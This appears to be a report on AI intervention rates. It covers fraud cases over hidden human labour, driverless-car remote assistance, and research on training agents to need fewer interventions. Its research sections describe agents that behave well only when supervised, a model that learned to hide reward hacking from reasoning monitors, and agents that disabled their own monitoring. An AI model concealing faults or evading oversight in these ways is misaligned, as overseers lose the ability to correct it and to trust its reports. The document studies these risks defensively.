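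The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, found that both rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto began installing its own software in September 2022. The software turned customers' speech into text, and a remote worker, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered every order. A newer version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, could complete some orders alone but still needed a worker for about 70% of orders.

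Presto's later disclosures give four different intervention rates for its own software:

| Who counts | Which restaurants | Orders with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant staff | Selected locations | 5% or less |
| Restaurant staff | All locations | 15% on average |
| Anyone | Locations with the newer version | Over 70% |
| Anyone | Locations with the original version (most of them) | 100% |

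The staff-only rate is useful to a restaurant owner who wants to free an employee from taking orders and may not care who types them in. But investors were trying to judge whether the software could replace people, and Presto told them in five registration statements that the software eliminated human order taking.

Some of Presto's earlier figures of 95% to 99% came from its largest customer's restaurants, which used another company's software. That company provided the data, and Presto did not verify it independently.

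Several executives saw the problem, and one warned colleagues in January 2023 that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". The company explained the role of its off-site workers only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. Gizmodo noticed that Presto claimed in August 2023 to take "over 95%" of orders without any human intervention, but four months later claimed "up to 95%" without any intervention by restaurant staff.

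The SEC also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order requires Presto to stop violating securities law but imposes no fine.

### Nate's purchases

In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate promised to complete a purchase on any retail website after a single tap, "without human intervention". Prosecutors allege that the app's real automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed purchases by hand (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*).

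According to a parallel civil complaint by the SEC (2025), an investor asked in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied that the success rate was 93% to 97% for "the automation piece only", setting aside problems such as failed credit cards and items out of stock. For the company's target customers and the websites they used most, he put it above 99%. If the allegations are right, narrowing the definition and selecting the users were minor faults, because people were placing virtually all the orders. In June 2021 an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

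Investors could not have found this out by trying the app. According to the SEC, Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers would complete those investors' orders promptly. Nate had an internal dashboard for its automation rate, but prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret.

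Late in 2021, Nate added bots that completed a significant share of purchases without manual work. Its rate of human help must have fallen, but the bots worked only on websites they had been trained on. Investors thought they were paying for general-purpose AI, and they could not have learned from even an accurate intervention rate that Nate lacked it.

Saniger pleaded not guilty, as MLex reported in *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) describes the case as the first over AI disclosures headed for trial rather than settlement, with a status conference set for November 5, 2026. Earlier settlements left it unclear how misleading a claim about automation has to be before it counts as fraud.

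### Seven companies and one question

People still help driverless cars remotely. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how often this happens. He requested the number of remote help sessions per mile or per trip, and the share of sessions in which human input changed the car's driving plan (Markey, 2026).

None of the seven disclosed how often their workers step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which he published on March 31. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency for Aurora's driverless trucks "varies". The companies dealt with the question as follows:

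| Company | Answer on frequency |
|---|---|
| Aurora | It varies; operational details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | Confidential business information; the figures are not comparable and could mislead |
| Motional | No rate, but one kind of request has become a smaller share of the total |
| Nuro | Specific details could reveal confidential information or create security risks |
| Tesla | Skipped the question; some answers would reveal trade secrets |
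| Waymo | Requests per mile have fallen, but no figure |
| Zoox | No figure |

Motional's answer is an example of selective publication. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, and Motional says in its letter that the share is now about 6%. The company credits better lane changes and other avoidance maneuvers, which is plausible, but the share would also have fallen if other requests had become more common. For example, if total requests had grown fifteenfold, workers would be helping with as many obstacles as before.

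### What remote assistants do

*Remote assistance* is guidance that a person gives from a distance to a driverless vehicle that cannot determine how to proceed. For example, when a Motional car's pickup area is blocked, the car stops and sends an assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The car then checks whether the maneuver is safe and can reject it. Waymo's assistants also handle simpler requests, such as checking whether a car is clean.

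In *remote driving*, by contrast, a person controls the steering, brakes and accelerator from a distance. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro say their assistants cannot do this. Tesla says in its letter that its workers can do so as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained worker move a stopped car a short distance onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

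A count of takeovers can miss remote assistance. Markey's letter cites a former Waymo remote operator who told Reuters in 2021 that he had to intervene around 30 times a day. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in California for all of 2020. These numbers may well describe different things, since a car can stay in autonomous mode while receiving advice, and California's rule covered only driving in that state. However, the operator used the word "disengage", and Markey calls the discrepancy unexplained.

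### The companies' case for saying less

The companies argue that guiding a car is different from controlling it. Waymo's assistants answer requests from the cars rather than watching them for mistakes. A car sometimes sends a request when it could confidently proceed without help, and it keeps making its own decisions while it waits. According to Waymo's letter, the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. A raw count of requests would therefore exaggerate how much the cars depend on people.

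Asking for help can also be the safe choice. A car that stops at an unfamiliar emergency scene and asks for advice will look worse in a table of help requests than one that guesses how to proceed. Even in a letter asking the federal road safety agency to investigate, Markey (2026) wrote that remote assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard.

These are good reasons not to rank companies by requests per mile, but they don't justify withholding the figure. Markey had also asked for the share of sessions that changed the driving plan, which would have excluded requests that Waymo's cars resolved on their own. May Mobility makes a stronger objection, that nobody has standardized these figures. Seven companies might well have used seven definitions, as they did in California, but they could have published those definitions with the numbers.

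Cars do not always ignore bad advice. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. How often people give advice therefore matters for safety, even when the car remains in control.

Waymo's published staffing figure puts a useful upper limit on human time but hardly limits the possible number of requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time. That makes 11,760 hours of staff time a week, or less than two minutes for each of the company's 400,000 weekly paid trips, including the time assistants spend waiting for a request. But if an answer takes ten seconds, the same staff could answer about one request for every mile the fleet drives.

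A company may refuse to publish its intervention rate because competitors could learn about its costs and weaknesses from it, so a refusal is not evidence that the rate is high. But Saniger allegedly gave trade secrecy as his reason for hiding Nate's figures, and outsiders who see only the refusal can't tell whether such a claim is honest. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he plans to introduce a bill with "robust reporting requirements".

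### What would make a reported rate credible

Before it starts counting, a company should publish a definition of intervention that covers everyone who helps, wherever they work and whoever employs them. It should also fix the reporting dates in advance, so that it can't skip a bad quarter, and report on all the agent's work. Presto averaged 85% without staff intervention across all the restaurants with its software, while its 95% figure came from a selection of them.

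Auditors need access to the raw logs, because a summary already reflects the company's choices about what to count. The driverless-car companies have such logs. In the letters to Markey, Aurora says it records sessions under each worker's ID, May Mobility says it has a database of interactions, and Tesla describes weekly audits of selected sessions. An outside auditor who signed a confidentiality agreement could check the rate without publishing the logs. That would protect most trade secrets, though competitors would still see the rate.

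A company may leave some of its human helpers out of its logs, so an auditor should compare the logs with payrolls and contractors' invoices. An auditor who did this at Nate would quickly have had questions about the hundreds of people in its call center. Auditors should also place test orders under names the company doesn't know, so that it can't give those orders special treatment.

The company should publish a second measure that doesn't improve when the company manipulates the first. Paid hours of human help would reveal hidden labor. If the travel company hands 150 bookings to contractors, its intervention rate drops from 20% to 5%, but the hours people spend on bookings stay about the same.

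Accuracy would have been a poor check on Presto, because the hidden workers improved it. An executive wrote in January 2022 that accuracy could reach 95% or more "with humans". Accuracy does help detect when a company lowers its intervention rate by leaving mistakes uncorrected. Paid hours would also fall, and only the errors would rise, so a company needs to report both paid hours and accuracy. Waymo's crash record has the same limitation as Presto's accuracy. The company reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. That is strong evidence about the safety of the whole service, including its remote assistants, but it doesn't measure how much help the cars needed.

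## What happens when agents are optimized to need fewer interventions

A company can lower its intervention rate by changing how it counts interventions, as Presto did, or by changing the agent. Changing the agent is often the honest option, but training it to need less help may produce an agent that makes just as many mistakes and is corrected less often.

### Three ways to lower the rate

An agent's intervention rate can fall for three quite different reasons:

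- *Fewer faults.* The agent makes fewer mistakes, so its supervisor has less to correct.
- *Less noticeable faults.* The agent makes as many mistakes, but the supervisor catches fewer of them, perhaps because a confident summary leaves out a failed test.
- *Fewer chances to step in.* The agent does in one script what would have taken forty separate steps, or finishes the job before the supervisor looks.

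Giving the supervisor fewer chances to step in isn't always bad. Microsoft's agent Prudentia needed fewer approvals because it took its security policy into account when planning.

Suppose a developer trains an agent with the reward

reward = tasks accepted − 0.5 × interventions

Over 100 tasks, the agent makes 20 faults. Its supervisor catches half of them, has the agent fix those, and eventually accepts all 100 tasks. The table compares that starting point with three changes to the agent:

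| What changes | Faults | Interventions | Missed faults | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 10 | 10 | 95 |
| The agent makes half as many faults | 10 | 5 | 5 | 97.5 |
| Faults are half as noticeable | 20 | 5 | 15 | 97.5 |
| The supervisor sees half as much of the work | 20 | 5 | 15 | 97.5 |

All three changes earn the same extra 2.5 points, although two of them let 50% more faults through. Training will tend to favor whichever change is easiest to learn. On tasks that are too hard for the agent, making fewer faults may not be the easiest change.

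The same penalty discourages useful questions. Suppose a request is ambiguous, the agent would guess wrong 40% of the time, and the supervisor would notice half of the wrong guesses. If a question counts as an intervention, the agent loses 0.5 points every time it asks. If it guesses, the supervisor corrects it 20% of the time, so it loses only 0.1 points on average. Even if she noticed every wrong guess, the average loss would be just 0.2 points.

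A developer can create similar incentives without an explicit penalty. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this may happen when a company trains agents on the approvals of tired supervisors. If the supervisors approve fluent explanations and easy-to-skim plans without checking them carefully, training will produce more of both, whether or not the work is right. The argument draws on research on automation and on chatbots that flatter their users, and the paper includes no experiment that tests it on agents.

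Agents sometimes reduce oversight more directly. OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after taking routine coding instructions as permission to do so, and that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### Wink, an automatic nudge

The Meta engineers who built Wink (Nanda, Khan et al., *Wink*, 2026) lowered the intervention rate without making it the target. They began with coding sessions that the company's programmers had marked with a "dislike" and sorted the problems into three groups: departing from the instructions, getting stuck in a loop, and repeatedly misusing tools. A language model then found at least one such problem in 29% of about 43,000 ordinary stretches of agent work.

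Wink is a second AI system that reads the agent's record every few steps. When it detects one of these problems, it adds an instruction to the conversation. For example, it may tell the agent to stop rereading an unchanged file and use the copy already in its history. The agent keeps working while Wink reads, and the programmer never sees the instruction.

To test Wink, Meta split its live traffic in half for 15 days and switched the system on for one half:

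| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) | 0.0096 |
| Text processed per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Engineers' interventions per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if Wink had no effect. The p-value for interventions implies that the true reduction was probably between 1% and 8%. The fall in running time could easily be due to chance.

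Wink's effect on interventions is small compared with its effect on the problems it looks for. In a separate comparison, detected problems were about 19% less common when Wink gave instructions than when it only monitored. The difference isn't surprising, since programmers also intervene when they need to supply missing information or have changed their minds, and Wink can't prevent either.

The drop in failed tool calls suggests that the agent made fewer mistakes, or at least repeated them less often. Nanda and colleagues don't report how many faults remained in the finished code, so their trial can't rule out that programmers also missed more of them. But there is little reason to expect this, because Wink reacts to specific problems and nothing in its design rewards it for getting programmers to intervene less.

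The lower figure also leaves out Wink's own corrections. Wink intervened in more than 10,000 stretches of work during the trial, so a count that included automated interventions would probably have risen.

When an agent has drifted from its instructions, Wink's message sometimes leads it to stop and ask the programmer what to do. Nanda and colleagues call the extra user turns "not ideal", though they think correcting the drift was justified. If Meta made a low intervention rate the target, there is a risk that engineers would tune Wink to remove these stops.

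### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Theorists studied a simpler version of this problem before language-model agents existed. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how an agent could learn from experience without learning to avoid its off switch. They considered *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward.

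Their example is a warehouse robot. It earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 points on average. A robot that takes this into account will stay indoors and sort boxes, even though the person intervened only to keep it dry.

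Whether the robot learns this depends on its learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action toward

reward received + γ × value of the next situation

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The rules differ in how they value the next situation. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there. Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually came next, even if a person forced it.

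The robot's best action outside is to carry in a box, which is worth 1. If we ignore discounting and anything that happens later, Q-learning therefore values a trip outside at 1, however often it rains. Sarsa averages the 1 from dry days with the 0 from shutdowns, so it values the trip at 0.5 and keeps the robot indoors.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent like the Q-learning robot *safely interruptible*. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to groups of agents, defines this to mean that in the long run, the agent learns an equally good policy whether or not people interrupt its training. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property and that a small change gives it to Sarsa. They also proved that even an idealized agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could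 simulate can be made safely interruptible. This was their answer to the concern that a superintelligent agent would necessarily resist being shut down.

The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action, so people can't always interrupt it in the same place from the start. The proofs also require the robot to record a shutdown as an action of its own. If it instead records that it tried to carry a box and earned nothing, Q-learning too will estimate that carrying boxes outside is worth only 0.5.

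An explicit penalty for interventions can remove the protection in the same way. If a developer subtracts half a point from a session's total score whenever a person steps in, training attributes the deduction to the agent's own choices, and avoiding interventions becomes part of the task.

### Agents that learn around their supervisors

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any case where the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose. They found that the training objective determines how the agent responds, and illustrated this with a small task.

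The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. In either place it can do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

| | Do the task | Exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs it in a simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. Nobody checks an agent that chooses to work in the simulation.

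Langlois and Everitt trained agents with four methods. *Virtual Sarsa* values the next situation by the action the agent would have chosen, and *empirical Sarsa* by the action that was carried out. *Evolution strategies* try out variations of the agent's whole behavior and keep what raises the total reward. Each method produced the same behavior in all 100 training runs:

| Method | Where it works | What it does there | Reward |
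|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Tries to exploit the flaw; the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Exploits the flaw, after behaving well when simulated | 3 |

None of the agents learned to do the task properly in reality, which would have earned 2 points. The Q-learning agent ignored the supervisor and got caught every time. The empirical Sarsa agent went where there was no supervision, so nobody could step in. The agent trained with evolution strategies behaved well only when the supervisor was checking. Its intervention rate was zero and the Q-learning agent's was 100%, even though both were trying to do the same thing.

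Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent is probably preferable, despite its very poor score, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. A low intervention rate would have hidden the flaw.

However, an agent that ignores interventions can also ignore changes to its actions that it should learn from. In another test, an agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning drank the whisky because it ignored this effect, just as it ignored interruptions. The methods that avoided the whisky also learned to disable their off switch in a separate test. An agent can pass both tests only if its designer decides in advance which changes to its actions the agent should learn from.

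These are toy problems with a handful of situations. Companies commonly train language models by reinforcing whole attempts that ended with a high reward, not with tables of values. This is closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning, so the least reassuring row of the table is probably the most relevant. Something similar has also happened outside toy problems. Langlois and Everitt cite earlier work in which a learned filter blocked an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

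A good score on an interruption test can also be an accident. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of classic safety puzzles into text and gave them to four language models from 2025 without explaining the goal. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, got a nearly perfect safety score on the interruption puzzle. Its written reasoning showed that it didn't avoid the square where it could be interrupted because it mistook the square for an object to collect. It moved onto the square, was shut down, and concluded that it had picked the object up.

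Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on some of the other puzzles. The visible reward went up, but the hidden safety score did not improve and sometimes got worse. In one of these puzzles, taking a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present. In the tests without training, all four models took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present.

### Google's training accident

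The closest evidence from a large AI developer is about a model's written reasoning. Models such as Gemini write out their thinking before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the reasoning as well.

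The model mostly learned to stop mentioning them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Terms about shortcuts in the written reasoning | −61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | +26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions track the real number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement.

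Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grading process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the earlier one.

The accident makes it more plausible that a penalty on interventions would produce hidden faults, because both penalize a sign of a fault, and an agent can remove the sign and keep the fault. It can't be used to estimate how many faults would be hidden. No person supervised this model or stepped in, and leaving a sentence out of its reasoning may be easier for a model than hiding a defect from a programmer who runs the code. The run was also small and played no part in any released model.

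A direct test would be to train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, penalize only one for interventions, and have auditors count the faults that supervisors missed in each.

Light pressure of this kind may even help. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier study of coding agents, reports that adding a monitor's judgment of agents' written reasoning to the training reward made the agents more capable and better aligned, as long as the optimization was light.

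### Charging for missed faults

The most direct repair to the reward is to charge for missed faults as well as interventions. In the example with 100 tasks, suppose each missed fault costs three points:

| What changes | Reward before | Reward with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 65 |
| The agent makes half as many faults | 97.5 | 82.5 |
| Faults are half as noticeable | 97.5 | 52.5 |
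| The supervisor sees half as much of the work | 97.5 | 52.5 |

Making fewer faults is now the only change that improves the agent's score. In general, the penalty for a fault the supervisor misses has to be higher than the penalty for an intervention. Otherwise, the agent still gains by getting a fault past the supervisor.

This also makes useful questions worthwhile. For the ambiguous request, the agent now loses 0.7 points on average by guessing (0.1 from corrections and 0.6 from wrong guesses that nobody notices) and 0.5 by asking. With these numbers, it should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above about 29%, and otherwise guess.

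Missed faults are hard to penalize because somebody has to find them first. A developer who audits 5% of tasks has to deduct 60 points for each fault an audit finds to make the average penalty for a missed fault three points. Rare, heavy penalties make training erratic. If auditors rely on the same summaries as the supervisor, the agent may also learn to make faults that neither notices. Hidden tests are better, and so is comparing the agent's account of its work with the log of its actions, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

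### Rewarding good questions

A developer could instead reward well-timed questions directly. This is easiest in a test such as HiL-Bench, where the researchers removed the missing details themselves and so know which questions are relevant. In everyday work, nobody has a list of relevant questions. The developer could reward questions whose answers changed what the agent did next, but that would also reward an agent for asking something it could have looked up.

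The size of the reward for asking questions also matters, because an agent has a reason to ask as many as it can if the reward for each one exceeds the penalty. It seems safer to penalize each question only for the few seconds or minutes it takes, which is usually much less than the penalty for a correction, and to rely on the penalty for missed faults to make the agent ask when it should.

### Keeping the rate out of training

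The remaining option is to leave interventions out of the reward. The developer trains the agent on whether its work is right and uses the intervention rate only as a check. Google treats written reasoning similarly, and Dragan and Popa cite the accident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A company can decide to keep a measure out of training and still train on it by accident, as Google did. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, criticizes Anthropic for similar accidents and warns that they can give a misleading picture of how current models behave. Interventions would be at least as hard to keep out of training, because a company that trains on users' approvals and complaints is already using much of the same information.

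The intervention rate can also influence an agent without being part of its training reward. If a company tests twenty versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest interventions, it may pick the version whose faults are hardest to see. Choosing among twenty versions optimizes for a low rate far less strongly than millions of training steps would, but the company should still audit each version's finished work before it chooses.

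For agents that do office work or write software, keeping the intervention rate out of training seems the best default, since developers can often test the work itself. This default suits robots less well, because a person's takeover may be the only clear sign that something went wrong, and some researchers use takeovers as a reward signal in training. A developer who includes interventions in the reward should penalize missed faults more heavily than interventions and have a way to detect those faults in place before training starts.

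## Interventions as both metric and training signal in robot learning

Robotics researchers often count human takeovers and also train on them. A person watches a robot arm attempt a task and takes control when the arm gets stuck or is about to drop something, often using a SpaceMouse (a knob that moves in three dimensions). The software stores the correction and uses it to improve the robot's *policy*, the program that chooses each movement. Over many attempts, the person takes over less, and researchers report the falling share of human control as progress.

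The same takeovers therefore serve as both training data and a measure of reliability, and a person who steps in to teach the robot behaves differently from one who steps in to measure its performance.

### Copying the corrections

The simplest way to train a robot is *behavioral cloning*, in which the policy copies recorded human demonstrations. But a small error can put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes a bigger error. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) collects the missing examples by letting the policy drive until a person judges the situation unsafe. The person then has sole control until they hand it back. HG-DAgger adds only the person's recovery actions to the demonstrations and retrains the policy on all of them.

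The task was to steer around parked cars. Training began with 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In a short test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the final policy never collided or left the road, while a policy trained by plain cloning collided once and left the road six times.

The policy copies whatever the person does, so the method relies on that person to spot danger quickly and recover well. It also yields less new training data as the policy improves. The last round produced fewer than 2,000 new actions because the policy was already avoiding most situations that called for a takeover.

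With HG-DAgger, somebody has to watch all the time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot ask for help instead, when either of two estimates is high:

- *Novelty* is how much several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data, disagree about what to do next.
- *Risk* is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from here.

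The supervisor sets an intervention budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the software sets each threshold so that only 1% of the situations the robot has visited exceed it. The supervisor keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to hers and the risk is low. The policy is then trained to imitate her actions. She no longer has to notice when the robot needs help, but she has to be available and good at the task.

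An intervention rate from such a robot is largely a setting. In a simulated task, threading a ring over a peg, the robot asked because of novelty in 1.15% of steps and because of risk in 0.79%, both close to the 1% budget. Hoque and colleagues also tested each finished policy with and without help:

| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Interventions per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
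| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.15 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty estimate | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 |

The last version needed the fewest interventions but was the worst of the three. It probably did not request help when it should have, and the average covers only successful attempts, so it leaves out that version's eight failures. The first two versions look equally good with help, although one is clearly better without it.

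In a second study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though people using HG-DAgger skipped the game to watch all three robots. A robot that asks for help when it needs it has a longer neglect time, meaning it can safely go unwatched for longer.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also learn from the moment of the takeover. Their system, Sirius, sorts every time step into four groups and changes how much each one counts in training. The shares in the second column are invented, and the rest follows from the system's rules:

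| Kind of data | Share collected | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot's ordinary actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Robot's last 15 actions before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Human corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Sirius trains a policy to imitate reweighted data. Corrections always make up half of that data, and the 15 actions before a takeover get zero weight because they last about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. This approach relies on the assumptions that corrections are good, that the trouble began within those two seconds, and that any earlier action the operator did not interrupt is worth copying.

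After three rounds, Sirius outperformed the best earlier methods by 27% on two real tasks, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Humans were also doing a smaller share of the work by then. Only one operator worked on each task, so the results may partly reflect that person's habits.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the best data to delete when memory runs out. Deleting the attempts with the least intervention worked best, which means the attempts that look worst by the metric were the most useful for training. A policy trained on the 500 attempts that remained did at least as well as one trained on the full set (more than 3,000 attempts in one task).

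### RLIF: the takeover as a penalty

A robot that only imitates can hardly become better than its supervisor. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, start from the observation that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their method ignores the quality of the correction and learns from its timing, with the reward

r(t) = −1 if the person takes over at step t + 1, and 0 otherwise

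The training data includes every step taken by the robot or the person, along with a few initial demonstrations. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then updates the policy and its estimates of each action's value. The person's corrections can be clumsy, but she has to be more likely to step in after a bad action than after a good one.

Suppose a robot has to push a peg into a hole, and each later reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it:

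| Step | What happens | Reward | Total from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot lifts the peg | 0 | −0.81 |
| 2 | Robot moves it over the hole | 0 | −0.9 |
| 3 | Robot tilts the peg and pushes | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Person takes over and straightens it | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Robot pushes the peg in | 0 | 0 |

The tilt gets the full penalty, and the steps that led to it get a discounted share. If the robot keeps the peg upright next time and nobody takes over, the total for every step is 0, so the robot learns to prefer those actions.

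The robot's total reward is the negative of the discounted number of human takeovers, so the metric has become the training objective. Inserting the peg adds no reward, and a robot that held the peg in the air forever would also score 0 unless the person lost patience and took over. A falling intervention rate therefore shows that the algorithm is working as designed, but only a separate test can show whether the robot has learned the task. Luo and colleagues ran such tests on a real arm, with 20 trials for each task. The arm inserted the peg in every trial after 20 minutes of training, and unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials after seven rounds.

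### A supervisor with bad timing

The theory behind RLIF models the supervisor as someone who compares the robot's action with her own. If hers is better by more than a margin δ, she takes over with probability β. Otherwise she takes over with probability 1 − β. A bad action therefore earns −β on average and an acceptable one −(1 − β):

| β | Bad action | Acceptable action | What the robot can learn |
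|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.05 | To avoid bad actions, quickly |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 | The same, but from much noisier data |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Nothing |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | To prefer bad actions |

Assuming that β is above 0.5, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_own) + δ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)

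V* is the value of the best policy, V_own is the value of the supervisor's own way of doing the task, and V_judge is the value of the policy she judges the robot against. ε measures how often the robot's actions differ from theirs, and γ is the discount. The corresponding limit for imitation contains only V* − V_own, so a supervisor who judges well but performs the task poorly can train a better robot by objecting to its actions than by demonstrating. The margin δ also matters because, with γ at 0.99, the last term is 100 times δ × ε, and small faults that she lets pass can add up.

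Simulations of a two-legged walker agree with this. The supervisor's own walking scored about 20, where 100 is the score of a reference expert, and the researchers varied only her timing:

| When the supervisor steps in | Robot's final score |
|---|---|
| By an expert standard | 103 |
| By a mediocre standard | 67 |
| By a poor standard | 34 |
| At random | 19 |

HG-DAgger, which imitated the same supervisor, scored 12.

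A constant β accounts for a supervisor's random slips but not for a blind spot. If she never notices the robot scratching the pegs, scratching earns 0, the highest reward available, so training doesn't discourage it, however good her timing is otherwise.

### HIL-SERL: corrections plus a reward for the task

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, avoid that problem by rewarding the result. (Jianlan Luo is the first author of both papers.) In their system, HIL-SERL, an image classifier gives a reward only when the task is complete. The system also learns from 20 to 30 demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and a person's corrections.

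The software stores the robot's own steps in one dataset, human demonstrations in another, and human corrections in both. Each update draws half its examples from each dataset, which gives the small amount of human data extra influence. The update adjusts the estimated value of each action and then the policy. The robot can become better at the task than the person who trained it, because it is rewarded for finishing the task rather than for imitating that person.

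HIL-SERL assumes that the human operator follows the paper's advice to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. If the operator keeps taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, the robot comes to overestimate its chances of success in situations it can't yet handle.

These were striking results in 2024, each from 100 trials:

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
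|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

The corrections were essential for the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard panel. The paper also reports that the intervention rate, the share of time steps under human control averaged over 20 attempts, had reached zero by the end of training.

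### π∗0.6 and the work of 2026

More recent robots usually start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The company Physical Intelligence trained one such model on the model's own experience, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π∗0.6*. A second network estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. The software uses those estimates to label each recorded action "positive" or "negative", and the model learns to produce positive ones. The software labels every human correction positive, on the assumption that experts correct well.

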